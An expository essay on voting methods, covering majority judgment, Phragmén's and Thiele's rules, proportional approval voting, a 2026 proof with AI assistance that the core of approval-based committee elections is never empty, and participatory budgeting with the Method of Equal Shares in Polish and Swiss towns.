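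Numerical scores can lead voters to compare candidates as well. Baujard and Igersheim also asked voters to score candidates 0, 1 or 2 without explaining the numbers. On average, each voter gave a 2 to 1.68 candidates, close to the 1.64 candidates who shared the highest grade on a typical Orsay ballot. Balinski and Laraki infer that a 2 meant "my favourite" rather than any particular level of merit. They expect that voters would have behaved differently with a scale of −1, 0 and 1, although it is mathematically equivalent.

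The question people are asked matters at least as much as the scale they answer on. In a March 2007 poll, 60% of respondents said that Bayrou would be a good president, against 59% for Sarkozy and 49% for Royal. When asked whether they personally wanted each candidate to win, 36% said yes for Royal, 33% for Bayrou and 29% for Sarkozy.

The Popular Primary asked voters how good each candidate would be "to win for ecology and social justice in the presidential election" (Daily Kos's translation). A month earlier, a poll in Mieux Voter's *Etude sur le jugement majoritaire* (2021) had asked how good each candidate would be as president, on a seven-grade scale. A voter could think a candidate would govern well but was unlikely to win, so a "good" in the primary need not mean the same as a "good" in the poll.

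### Overruled majorities

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, objected early on that majority judgment can go against a large majority. La Grande Conversation's *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire* (2023) gives an extreme case, adapted from Laslier:

| Voters | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Excellent | Very good |
| 50 | Acceptable | To reject |
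| 1 | Acceptable | Fairly good |

Candidate 2 wins with a median of "fairly good" against "acceptable", although 100 of the 101 voters prefer candidate 1. Balinski answers that real grades are never distributed like this, and that majority rule can make mistakes too. In the 2012 poll, Hollande's grades were better than Sarkozy's at every level of the scale. Yet Balinski constructs an example, as artificial as Laslier's, with exactly the same totals, in which 60% of voters slightly prefer Sarkozy and 26% prefer Hollande, most of them strongly. A milder conflict occurred on real ballots in one of the three Orsay precincts, where Royal won under majority judgment although the grades implied that Bayrou would have beaten her by 53.5% to 46.5%.

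Laslier's deeper objection is that the best median can satisfy one half of the population while neglecting the other. Suppose voters are spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, with 49% in the left half and 51% in the right half, and each grades a position by how close it is. Majority judgment picks the position that has half the voters within the shortest distance, regardless of how far away the others are. That position is near 0.75, with half the voters within 0.25 of it, although the median voter stands at about 0.51.

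Balinski considers the model too simple and welcomes the wider range of positions that could win. He also argues that no voter is ignored, since adding or removing any voter can shift the median. But this shows only that every ballot can affect the result. Voters on the far left would still get a position three-quarters of the line's length away from their own.

### When voting backfires

Majority judgment also has a no-show paradox, in which people get a worse result by voting than by staying away. In Laslier's example, nine friends grade two restaurants. The medians are "fairly good" for A and "acceptable" for B, so they choose A. Two latecomers then grade A "excellent" and B "very good". A's median stays the same, but B's rises to "good", so the group switches to B.

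Balinski calls this practically impossible in a large electorate, because B's median has to skip a grade that nobody gave it. But the tie-break can produce the paradox without such a gap. Suppose 100 voters give A and B the same median of "fairly good". For A, 40 voters are above the median and 30 below; for B, 45 are above and 46 below. The largest of these groups is the 46 below B's median, so A wins. If three more people grade A "very good" and B "good", the largest group becomes the 48 above B's median, and B wins. This still requires nearly equal numbers above and below B's median, so it should be uncommon.

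Averages avoid the problem, since a voter who scores A above B always improves A's total relative to B's. *Deepest Voting* (2021) treats the mean and the median as members of one family of rules and shows that only the mean avoids it. Balinski accepts this advantage but considers it too small to make up for how easily voters can manipulate an average.

In *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting* (2020), Balinski and Laraki prove that majority judgment with three grades also avoids the paradox, and *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) considers that version for the same reason. However, a ballot with three grades lets voters express less. Only 13% of the Orsay voters used three grades or fewer, and Balinski and Laraki had earlier taken this as a sign that three were not enough.

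## Proportional approval voting: from Swedish elections to a 2026 proof

The elections described so far filled one or two places. When there are more places to fill, choosing the options with the most votes can give every place to the largest group. Sweden had this problem in the 19th century. In its larger cities, each voter could list as many names as there were seats, and the candidates with the most votes won. Stockholm chose 22 members of parliament this way in 1887. Officials found that one of the winners owed back taxes and threw out all 6,206 ballots with his name. All 22 winners lost their seats to candidates with far fewer votes, and the majority in parliament changed.

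*Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (Janson, 2016) describes the history of two voting rules intended to give minorities seats in proportion to their numbers while letting voters continue to choose individual candidates from any party or none. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén published the first in 1894, and the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele responded with the second in 1895.

### Thiele's rule

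Thiele supposed that a voter's satisfaction depends on how many of their approved candidates win, and he chose the slate with the highest total satisfaction. The result depends on how much satisfaction each additional approved winner adds. If each adds as much as the first, the rule is approval voting, which Thiele thought suitable for electing a government. If only the first adds any, the rule maximises the number of voters who approve of at least one winner. Thiele recommended this for a committee of inquiry, where he saw no point in having several members with the same opinion.

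For a representative assembly he chose something in between. The first approved candidate adds 1 to a voter's satisfaction, the second adds 1/2 and the third 1/3. A voter with *u* approved candidates on the slate therefore contributes

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*u*.

This is proportional approval voting, or PAV. The name dates from 2001, when Forest Simmons reinvented the rule. An early critic, Tenow, objected that Thiele had picked these numbers to get a proportional result and that the "satisfaction" was a fiction. The objection seems fair, but it matters little if the aim is proportionality and the numbers produce it.

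Finding the best slate means comparing a great many, and Thiele pointed out that 30 candidates for 10 seats allow 30,045,015 combinations. For practical use, he proposed a sequential version that fills one seat at a time. A ballot counts as one vote until a candidate on it wins, then as half a vote until a second one wins, then as a third of a vote, and so on. The candidate with the highest total takes the next seat.

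Phragmén and Thiele tried their rules on the 1893 election in Stockholm's fifth constituency, which had five seats. There were 1,463 ballots, excluding those with rare combinations of names. The same four candidates win seats under the old rule and the new ones. Under the old rule, the fifth seat went to Olsson, who was on 704 of these ballots, while Östberg was on 428. But 680 of Olsson's ballots also named the four candidates already elected, so each counts as a fifth of a vote under Thiele's sequential rule. Olsson's total falls to 143 and Östberg's to 174, and the seat goes to Östberg or to Palm, who appeared on the same ballots as Östberg.

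### Sweden from 1909 to 1921

Sweden introduced proportional representation in 1909, together with universal suffrage for men. By then parties dominated politics, so the law first allocated seats to parties by D'Hondt's method, which divides each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and awards the seats to the largest results. Thiele's sequential rule then decided which of a party's candidates took its seats.

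Many politicians feared decapitation, a tactic in which a few outsiders vote for a party's minor candidates to lift them above its leader. This can work when the party's supporters all vote for the same list, because its candidates then tie. Lawmakers therefore added a ranking rule. A candidate whose name came first on more than half of a party's ballots took its first seat. If more than two-thirds of the ballots had the same first two names, the candidate named second took the second seat, and so on. This settled most contests, and in 1911 Thiele's rule filled only 18 of the 230 seats in the Second Chamber and 21 of the 150 in the First.

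Even so, the combination produced results that voters found hard to accept. A commission gave this example for a party with two seats:

| Ballots | Names, in order |
|---|---|
| 570 | D, E, F |
| 290 | E, F |
| 20 | F |

D takes the first seat under the ranking rule. Thiele's rule, which ignores the order of names, then counts the 570 ballots as half a vote each. E gets 575 votes and F gets 595, so F wins, although all but 20 voters had put E ahead of F. If 20 of the 290 voters who left D out to favour E had instead written D at the top of their ballots, D and E would have led more than two-thirds of all ballots and E would have won.

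Thiele's rule also had faults. In an example by Cassel, two camps of 4,200 and 1,710 voters compete for nine seats. Both camps support the same three popular candidates, and each also supports six of its own. The shared candidates win first, and the larger camp's candidates then take the other six seats. The rule treats each camp as if it had elected the three shared candidates by itself, which leaves the smaller camp with too little voting weight to elect a fourth.

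A well-organised party could exploit the rule as well. Tenow imagined 37 voters from one party and 13 from another, with three seats to fill. If everyone votes for their party's full list, the larger party wins two seats. But it can divide its votes:

- 1 voter marks only its first candidate
- 9 mark the first and second
- 9 mark the first and third
- 9 mark only the second
- 9 mark only the third

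The first candidate wins with 19 votes. The second and third then have 13.5 each, ahead of the smaller party's 13, so the larger party takes all three seats. If the smaller party learned of the plan, two of its members could foil it by adding the larger party's second candidate to their ballots. Janson knows of no party that tried such a scheme.

Phragmén's rule is much harder to exploit in this way. Every ballot gains voting power at the same steady rate, and a candidate wins as soon as their supporters together have one unit of unused power, which is then used up. Camps that support the same candidate therefore share the one unit, instead of each using up a full unit. In Cassel's example, the six remaining seats split four to two, and in Tenow's, the 13 voters can always secure a seat by voting for their own list.

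In 1913 the commission, which included Phragmén, recommended a version of his rule with ranked ballots. Each ballot counts only for the highest candidate on it who has not yet won. Sweden adopted this version in 1921, when women gained the vote. It is still in the election law, but since 1998 it has filled only the seats not filled by preference votes for individual candidates. Local councils still use a ranked version of Thiele's rule to elect their committees.

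### Ten statements for a hundred people

PAV can also choose statements. Suppose the 100 people in the earlier example (60 in group A, 30 in B and 10 in C) choose ten statements, and the compromise M is not available.

| Slate | Total approvals | PAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten A statements | 600 | 175.7 |
| Eight A, one B, one C | 520 | 203.1 |
| Six A, three B, one C | 460 | 212 |

Approval voting picks the first slate, while PAV picks the last, which gives each group places in exact proportion to its size but has 140 fewer approvals. In the first slate, the tenth A statement adds 60/10 = 6 points, while a first C statement would add 10.

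These are the same numbers that D'Hondt's method uses to divide seats between parties:

| Group | ÷1 | ÷2 | ÷3 | ÷4 | ÷5 | ÷6 | ÷7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8.6 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 10 | 7.5 | 6 | 5 | 4.3 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

The ten largest numbers are six of A's, three of B's and one of C's. Whenever voters divide into camps with entirely separate candidates, PAV, its sequential version and Phragmén's rule all give the same result as D'Hondt's method. They differ when candidates have supporters in several camps, as M does. With M available, the slates are:

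| Rule | Slate of ten |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | M and nine A statements |
| PAV | M, seven A and two B statements |
| Phragmén's rule | M, six A and two B statements, with a tie between a B and a C statement for the last place |

PAV counts M as a full statement for everyone who approves it, so M uses up C's claim to one place and a third of B's claim to three. Phragmén's rule divides M equally among its 75 supporters, so only 13% of it counts against C's ten members, who still compete for a statement of their own. Neither treatment is obviously right, because C's members do get a statement they approve, but they share it with 65 other people.

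Computing PAV's exact result is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every election, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The sequential version is fast and always reaches at least 63% of the best possible PAV score, but it can choose a different slate. Tenow gave a small example with two places, in which 12 voters approve D and E, 12 approve D and F, 10 approve only E and 10 approve only F. The sequential rule starts with D, who has the most approvals, and adds E or F. PAV chooses E and F, which gives each of the 44 voters one candidate they approve.

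### Free-riding on a popular option

Because an approved winner reduces a voter's claim to further places, voters can gain by leaving out an option that will win without them. Suppose B's members expect M to win anyway and leave it off their ballots. PAV then counts them as having no approved statement yet, so they get a third statement of their own in addition to M. C's members can do the same.

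| Who leaves M off their ballots | PAV's slate | Statements each member of B really approves | Statements each member of C really approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | M, seven A, two B | 3 | 1 |
| B | M, six A, three B | 4 | 1 |
| C | M, six A, two B, one C | 3 | 2 |
| B and C | Six A, three B, one C | 3 | 1 |

Either group gains a statement at A's expense if it acts alone. If both act, M has only 35 approvals left and drops off the slate. Members of B and C then get as many statements they approve of as if they had voted honestly, but the slate loses the only statement with support in all three groups.

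This tactic takes less planning than Tenow's scheme, because a voter only has to guess which option is safe. Cassel had described the loss that motivates it, using an example with three parties of equal size. One party also supports another's leading candidate, and under Thiele's rule it ends up with one seat fewer than the others. Phragmén's rule reduces the penalty for such support but doesn't eliminate it, and no proportional rule can remove the incentive entirely.

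### Three guarantees for groups

A total score does not show whether a particular group has been left out. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed guarantees that show this. With *n* voters and *k* places, a group has a claim to one place for every *n*/*k* members. This quota is 100/10 = 10 in the example.

The weakest guarantee is justified representation, or JR. If a quota of voters all approve the same option, at least one of them must have an approved option on the slate. A slate of ten A statements fails this test, because B's 30 members and C's ten approve nothing on it.

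Extended justified representation covers larger groups. If a group has *ℓ* quotas of voters who all approve the same *ℓ* options, at least one member must have *ℓ* approved options on the slate. A slate of eight A statements, one B and one C passes the first test but fails this one. B's members make up three quotas and agree on at least three statements, but each has only one approved statement on the slate.

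The definition requires only one satisfied member per group because, when groups overlap, a slate that satisfies every member of every such group may not exist. PAV does better than the definition requires. If 30 people approve a statement that PAV leaves out, they approve, on average, more than two of the statements on its slate.

Both guarantees protect only groups whose members approve the same options. The core, the strongest of the three, drops this condition. Any group may propose a set of options no larger than its share of places. A slate is in the core if no such proposal gives every member of the group more approved options than the slate does.

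Aziz and colleagues show the difference with 20 voters and ten places, so that two voters have a claim to one place:

| Voters | Approved options |
|---|---|
| 3 | S and T |
| 3 | S and U |
| 14 | Nine other options |

PAV chooses S and the nine others. The first six voters then have one approved option each. They make up three quotas, so they can propose S, T and U, which would give each of them two. Extended JR does not guarantee them more than one, because S is the only option that all six approve.

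Greedy coverage is the sequential form of Thiele's rule for committees of inquiry. At each step, it picks the option approved by the most people who approve none of the options already picked.

| Rule | JR | Extended JR | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | No | No | No |
| Sequential PAV | Only up to five places | No | No |
| Greedy coverage | Yes | No | No |
| Phragmén's rule | Yes | No | No |
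| PAV | Yes | Yes | Only for small slates |

Greedy coverage achieves JR. Suppose ten people were left with no chosen statement they approved, but all approved the same unchosen one. That statement was available in every round, so each of the ten rounds must have covered at least ten new people. The rounds would then have covered all 100 people, including these ten, which is a contradiction. The rule fails extended JR because it stops counting people once one statement they approve is chosen, even if their group is large enough to deserve more.

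Aziz and colleagues prove that a rule like PAV can violate JR if it counts a voter's second, third or any later option for more than 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and can violate extended JR if it counts any of them for less. A rule of this type therefore needs exactly Thiele's numbers to give large groups their share, which answers Tenow's objection. The Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget, also achieves extended JR without PAV's computational difficulty.

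### A question open for more than a decade

Aziz and colleagues left open whether every election has a slate in the core. In some elections, every slate might have given some group a valid objection, just as every option in a Condorcet cycle loses to another option.

Researchers settled the question for small elections first. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proved that PAV's slates are always in the core when there are up to seven places, and that at least one of its tied winners is in the core when there are eight. A different rule always selects a slate in the core when there are up to 15 candidates. At the end of 2025, *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) still described the general question as a major open problem, and every known rule failed to select a core slate in some election.

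In May 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters proved in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that the core is nonempty for any number of voters, as long as they cast at most seven different ballots. In September, *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* added the case of nine seats, with help from OpenAI's Codex.

That same month, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that the core is never empty, whatever the number of voters, candidates or places.

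### Payments and reserves

Their proof gives each voter an imaginary budget of 1. Voters pay for approved options on the slate and keep the rest as a reserve. The payments have to meet four conditions:

1. Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
2. No voter makes a payment larger than their reserve.
3. For every option left off the slate, its supporters' reserves add up to less than the quota.
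4. No option on the slate receives more than the quota.

If such payments exist, no group can object to the slate. To see why, suppose a group proposes an alternative that all its members prefer. Each member keeps paying the same amount as before for any option in both the slate and the proposal, and pays their whole reserve for each new option they approve.

Every member approves more options in the proposal than on the slate, so they gain a new approved option for each one they lose, plus at least one more. By the second condition, a reserve is at least as large as the payment it replaces. The extra new option takes one further reserve. Each member therefore pays at least 1 in total, so the group's total payment is at least its number of members.

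The fourth condition limits what each old option receives to one quota, and the third keeps each new option below one quota. A proposal with three options, at least one of them new, therefore receives less than three quotas in total. Since each member pays at least 1, the group has fewer than three quotas of members and no claim to three places. The same reasoning works for a proposal of any size.

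### Where PAV overcharges

Under PAV, a voter with *u* approved options on the slate can divide their budget into *u* + 1 equal parts, one for each of those options and one for the reserve. Becker and colleagues show that these equal payments always meet the first three conditions on a slate with the highest PAV score, but can fail the fourth.

In the example with 20 voters, the quota is 2. When the slate consists of S and the nine others, each of the first six voters pays 1/2 for S and keeps 1/2. S receives 3, which is too much because it exceeds the quota. If the six voters instead pay no more than 2 in total for S, they keep at least 4 between them. Then the supporters of T or those of U have at least 2 in reserve, which breaks the third condition.

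A slate with S, T, U and seven of the others works. Each of the six voters gives 1/3 to S and 1/3 to T or U, and keeps 1/3. S now receives exactly 2. Each of the other 14 voters divides their budget into eight equal parts, giving one to each of their seven options and keeping the eighth. Each of those options therefore receives 1.75, and the 14 voters' reserves total 1.75, below the quota. Anyone can check these sums to confirm that no group has a valid objection, without examining every possible group.

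### The harmonic entropy rule

The new rule chooses the slate and the payments together. It allows unequal payments so that no option receives more than the quota, but scores them lower than equal ones. Becker and colleagues call this score harmonic entropy because, like other measures of entropy, it is highest for an even spread.

If a voter divides their budget equally, their score is the same as under PAV. If the division is unequal, the calculation adds imaginary options one at a time until all shares are equal. It takes each one's share from the voter's largest shares, trimming them to a common level. The voter's score is the PAV score for the resulting equal division, minus, for each step, the largest share just before that step.

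Suppose a voter puts 1/3 toward S and keeps 2/3 in reserve. Trimming the reserve to 1/3 frees 1/3 for an imaginary option, leaving equal shares for two options and the reserve. The two options have a PAV score of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. Subtracting the original largest share, 2/3, gives 0.83. Under PAV, the same voter would count for 1.

The rule finds the best permitted payments for each slate and chooses the slate with the highest total. In the example this reverses PAV's order:

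| Slate | PAV score | Harmonic entropy | Can a group object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and nine others | 45.61 | 44.61 | Yes |
| S, T and eight others | 45.55 | 45.20 | No |
| S, T, U and seven others | 45.30 | 45.30 | No |

PAV gives the first slate full credit for satisfying six voters with S, even though they would have to pay 3 for it. The new rule caps the price at 2, and the slate scores lower because those voters have large reserves left unspent.

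The first, second and fourth conditions are part of the rule, so only the third needs to be proved for the winning slate. Suppose the slate does not meet it. Then the supporters of some missing option have at least a quota, *n*/*k*, in reserve, and adding that option raises the total score by at least *n*/*k*. The slate now has *k* + 1 options, one too many. The voters' budgets add up to *n*, and Becker and colleagues prove that removing a suitable option lowers the score by at most *n*/(*k* + 1). This loss is smaller than the gain, so the exchange produces a slate with a higher score, which contradicts the winning slate having the highest score.

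The argument that PAV satisfies extended JR also relies on swapping one option for another. The difficulty was to limit what each option could receive without invalidating that argument.

### Finding and checking a core slate

Finding the slate with the highest harmonic entropy is NP-hard, as is finding the winning slate under PAV, but the proof holds for any slate whose score no single exchange would raise by more than a small amount. A computer can find such a slate by starting with any slate and making exchanges that raise the score by more than this amount until none remain. For ten places, this takes at most 644 exchanges, however many people vote.

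The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the election, which theorists count as efficient, but the algorithm may still be slow in practice. The published version compares possible exchanges by repeatedly solving large optimisation problems. With ten places and 100 voters who all cast different ballots, each problem would have on the order of two million variables. Faster versions may well follow, but approval voting only requires counting approvals.

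The payments exist exactly when a slate satisfies a condition slightly stronger than the core, which Becker and colleagues call core+. This condition also rules out objections in which people take part fractionally and propose fractions of options. A computer can quickly test a slate for core+, whereas testing for the core is hard in general. An organiser could publish the payments alongside the result, so voters would not have to trust the program that found it.

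### GPT-6 Astra's part in the proof

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found both the voting rule and the proof that it works, in what Becker and colleagues describe as a lengthy interactive session. The researchers were first looking for an approximate result, in which only groups that exceed their fair share by some factor could object. The best published factor in 2025 was 3.65, and Astra first lowered it to about 2.065. The researchers kept asking for better bounds and other ways to measure progress, which eventually led to the harmonic entropy approach.

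The researchers suggested aiming for core+ instead of the core alone. They also checked and rewrote the proofs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the step-by-step definition of harmonic entropy, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped them understand why so little is lost when an option is removed. The ABCVotingLean project has since verified the main theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

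The research group Epoch AI had put the problem in a collection of open problems for AI. It had asked for an election with an empty core, but the theorem shows that no such election exists. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* now lists the problem as solved by humans and AI together. Peters told Epoch AI that the team would probably not have found the proof without Astra, but that Astra did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

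### What the core does not promise

The theorem applies to the approvals people mark on their ballots, which may differ from their actual views. When B's members leave M off their ballots and gain a fourth statement, the resulting slate is still in the core for those ballots. The theorem also doesn't account for options that people would have approved but left unmarked because they had never heard of them.

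It also measures satisfaction by counting approved options, regardless of how much people like each one. Six A statements count as six even if they are paraphrases of each other. This assumption is more than a convenience, because the theorem fails without it. Suppose six people fill three places, so that any two of them have a claim to one. Three of them care only about options F, G and H, and their preferences form a cycle:

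1. F over G over H
2. G over H over F
3. H over F over G

The other three have a similar cycle over three different options. Any slate of three includes at most one option from one of these sets. If that option is F, the second and third people both prefer H, and together they are entitled to propose it. The same happens with G or H, so every slate faces an objection and the core is empty. Becker and colleagues had already warned in May that their earlier methods do not extend to options with different values or costs.

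The core can also permit slates that many people would find odd. With ten places and M available, the slate of six A statements, three B and one C is in the core even though it omits M, which 75 of the 100 people approve. M's supporters cannot object, because no group of them is large enough to claim M along with everything else its members would need to be better off. Core+ excludes this slate because M's supporters have at least 17.5 in reserve, more than the quota of 10. They have at least that much because a voter's reserve is never smaller than an equal share of their budget.

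With a single place, the core excludes almost nothing. The quota is all 100 people, so an objection succeeds only if everyone approves one other option and nobody approves the winner. Both M and a statement that only C's ten members approve would be in the core.

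## Sharing a city budget: the Method of Equal Shares in Wieliczka and Aarau

The proof that the core is never empty gives each voter an imaginary budget to pay for approved options. The Method of Equal Shares uses imaginary payments to choose the winners. Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced it for slates in 2020. A year later, they and Grzegorz Pierczyński extended it to participatory budgeting, according to *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023). In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money, and the options have different prices.

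In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and then vote on them. The practice began in Brazil in the 1980s, and hundreds of cities now hold regular votes, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023). Warsaw lets voters approve up to 15 projects, Strasbourg has given each voter five points to distribute, and Kraków has asked voters to rank three projects. In 2024, Kraków funded 163 of 1,100 proposals with 46 million zł (€10.8 million), according to *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (Notes from Poland, 2025).

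### The greedy rule

Most cities fund projects in order from most votes to fewest, skipping any that cost more than the money left. Computer scientists call this the greedy rule.

Suppose groups A, B and C from the earlier example, with 60, 30 and 10 people, are districts voting on local projects instead of statements. The budget is $100,000, and each project costs $10,000. Every A project gets 60 votes, so the greedy rule funds ten A projects and nothing in B or C. District A would get the whole budget even without a majority, for example if it had 40 residents and there were three other districts of 20.

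Real votes show the same tendency in a less extreme form. The University of Warsaw reports that in Warsaw in 2021, 39% of voters directed 46% of the money to cycling projects. Another 4.5% wanted to renovate a school running track at a cost of 3.2% of the budget, but they got nothing.

The greedy rule also takes little account of cost. It funds a $50,000 project with 61 votes before five $10,000 projects with 60 votes each. Yang and colleagues note that this encourages people to bundle projects and inflate their costs.

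### Buying projects with equal budgets

The Method of Equal Shares works as follows when voters cast approval ballots:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Find the projects whose supporters together have enough money left to pay for them.
3. Split the cost of each of these projects equally among its supporters. Anyone who cannot afford an equal part pays all they have left, and the others make up the difference.
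4. Buy the project for which the largest individual payment is the smallest fraction of the cost, and deduct the payments.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no remaining project is affordable.

As long as all supporters can pay equal parts, this fraction is one divided by the number of supporters, so the project with the most votes comes first. In the example, each person starts with $1,000:

| District | Residents' money | Price per supporter | Projects bought |
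|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | $167 | 6 |
| B | $30,000 | $333 | 3 |
| C | $10,000 | $1,000 | 1 |

After six purchases, A's residents have no money left, and their votes for other A projects no longer count.

The order changes when some supporters are short of money. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ten voters and $1 million. One project costs $300,000 and has five supporters, but four of them have only $50,000 left after an earlier purchase. The fifth would have to pay $100,000, a third of the cost, so the project ranks as if it had three supporters. A $240,000 project whose four supporters can each pay $60,000 ranks ahead of it.

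In this example, the greedy rule spends the full $1 million on three projects and leaves three voters without any project they approve. Equal shares also funds three projects, but every voter approves at least one of them.

Other versions of the method compare the payments without dividing them by the cost, which favours cheap projects. If voters give points, supporters pay in proportion to their points until their money runs out. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026) describes the method as the only known rule for participatory budgeting with approval ballots that both guarantees extended justified representation (JR) and is fast to compute.

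### Spending what is left

The Method of Equal Shares often leaves much of the budget unspent, because the remaining money belongs to voters who want different projects. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues find that in real votes the method uses only 45% of the budget on average.

The same thing happens in the example if the compromise M is a $10,000 project. M's 75 supporters pay $133 each. A's residents can then afford five projects of their own and B's can afford two. C's residents have $8,667 left, which is $1,333 too little for a C project. The method stops with $20,000 unspent.

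A common remedy, called Add1, raises everyone's imaginary budget one unit at a time and reruns the method until the winners would cost more than the real budget. It then returns to the last result that fits and spends any remaining money by the greedy rule. Here, the sixth A project becomes affordable when each person has $1,078. At $1,134, a third B project and a C project both become affordable, which would bring the total to $110,000. Add1 therefore returns to M, six A projects and two B projects, and spends the last $10,000 on a seventh A project because it has the most votes.

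Proportional approval voting (PAV) chose the same slate in the same situation. But either B or C could have had the last project if it had needed slightly less money than the other.

### Three votes in 2023

Wieliczka, a Polish town near Kraków, was the first place to use the method, in April 2023. The town spent its "Green Million" on environmental projects. Aarau in Switzerland followed in June and Świecie in northern Poland in September.

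| | Wieliczka | Aarau | Świecie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1,000,000 zł | CHF 50,000 | 1,070,000 zł |
| Voters | 6,586 | 1,703 | 2,553 |
| Ballot | Any number of approvals | 10 points for at least three projects | At least three approvals |
| Projects on the ballot | 64 | 33 | 22 |
| Projects funded | 30 | 17 | 17 |

An equal share of Wieliczka's budget was about 151 zł per voter, and Add1 raised it to 313 zł. A project costing 100,000 zł therefore needed at least 320 supporters, while one costing 10,000 zł could win with 32. The winners cost 995,079 zł, so voters spent less than half their imaginary money.

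Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, compared the result with what the greedy rule would have chosen from the same ballots:

| | Equal shares | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters with at least one approved project funded | 82% | 72% |
| The same, among voters who approved two or more | 91% | 85% |
| Approved projects funded per voter | 1.61 | 1.47 |
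| Furthest distance from a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

Nineteen projects win under both rules. Equal shares also funds 11 smaller projects, with 2,414 votes in total, in place of four large ones with 1,453. The greedy rule would have left the south of the municipality without any project. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron worked on this analysis, so it comes partly from the method's inventors. It also assumes that people would have voted the same way under the greedy rule.

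Half of Wieliczka's voters approved only one project. If it lost, their money stayed unspent. *Świecie 2023* explains that the town of Świecie required voters to approve at least three projects partly for this reason. Świecie also excluded any project if the percentage of voters who supported it was less than a third of the percentage of the budget it would use. This rule removed one project, which cost 48.2% of the budget and had the support of 14.7% of voters.

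In Aarau, the greedy rule would have funded only seven projects, all in the central district or for the city as a whole, while equal shares funded projects in every district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. The winning projects ranged in cost from CHF 500 for a remembrance trail to CHF 10,000 for summer film nights at the swimming pool.

*Stadtidee*, the city's final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), describes more mixed results. The city had hoped for 5,000 voters. By the end of 2024, residents had completed nine of the 17 projects, five needed more time and three had failed. The city had also spent about CHF 59,000 on outside support, publicity and events, more than the whole budget for the projects. These costs and failures are weak evidence about the voting rule, but they show that a participatory budget depends on much else.

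Adoption has been slow since then. As of May 2026, *Election Results*, on the method's website, listed only these three city votes. A cultural committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used an adapted version in 2025. Its 38 residents distributed CHF 378,901 among 43 of 121 proposals, according to *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025). Pabulib, an online library of participatory budgeting votes, now shows other cities how their official winners compare with the projects that equal shares would have chosen.

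### When popular projects lose

Equal shares can reject a project while funding others that received far fewer votes. In Wieliczka, a project costing 8,300 zł won with 101 votes, while an eco-playground costing 74,000 zł lost with 292. The playground's supporters had spent part of their money on more popular projects and were 700 zł short. Another project, costing 50,000 zł, fell 2 zł short.

Defenders reply that these voters had already used their influence elsewhere. Supporters of a nature trail costing 100,000 zł had put 40,000 zł towards a more popular green space and 22,700 zł towards five other projects, which left them with 93,900 zł. This is a good answer for the supporters as a group, but it is less satisfying for someone who approved only the trail and got nothing because other supporters had spent their money on other projects.

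It also gives voters a reason to leave popular projects off their ballots, as PAV does. The trail might have won if roughly one in six of the voters who approved both it and the green space had left the green space unmarked.

A stranger case comes from Helenka, a district of Zabrze in Poland, which had a budget of 310,000 in 2020 and two proposals:

| Project | Cost | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Modernised sports facilities | 310,000 | 403 |
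| Plant sculpture | 6,000 | 11 |

The sculpture's supporters are entitled to about 8,000, so the Method of Equal Shares funds it. The remaining budget can't cover the sports facilities, and 97% of voters get nothing. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues point out that extended JR is as much at fault as the method, since any rule that satisfies extended JR has to fund the sculpture.

Wieliczka and Świecie had a safeguard against this. After running equal shares, they compared its result with the greedy one, which would be adopted if the ballots showed that more voters preferred it. In Helenka, the sports facilities would have won this comparison by 403 voters to 11. But a majority could also use this step to overrule a fair result. Cities could instead limit the cost of each project. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no clear case like Helenka in votes where no project cost more than 30% of the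 budget, but such a limit would also exclude some large, popular projects.

They also propose a new version that lets supporters overspend their budgets by a limited amount. In the ten-voter example, it funds four projects for $940,000, while the original method funds three for $710,000. The new version does not always satisfy extended JR, but in tests on real votes it came within one project of a strong form of that guarantee more than 95% of the time.

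Equal shares has a problem with points that it does not have with approvals. Suppose 100 voters can afford one of two equally expensive projects. Ninety-nine of them give the first project 100 points and the second 2, while the last voter gives the first 1 point and the second 2. Equal shares picks the second project because it compares projects by the most that any supporter pays per point, and for the first project that supporter is the voter who gave it 1 point.

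### Does it seem fair to voters?

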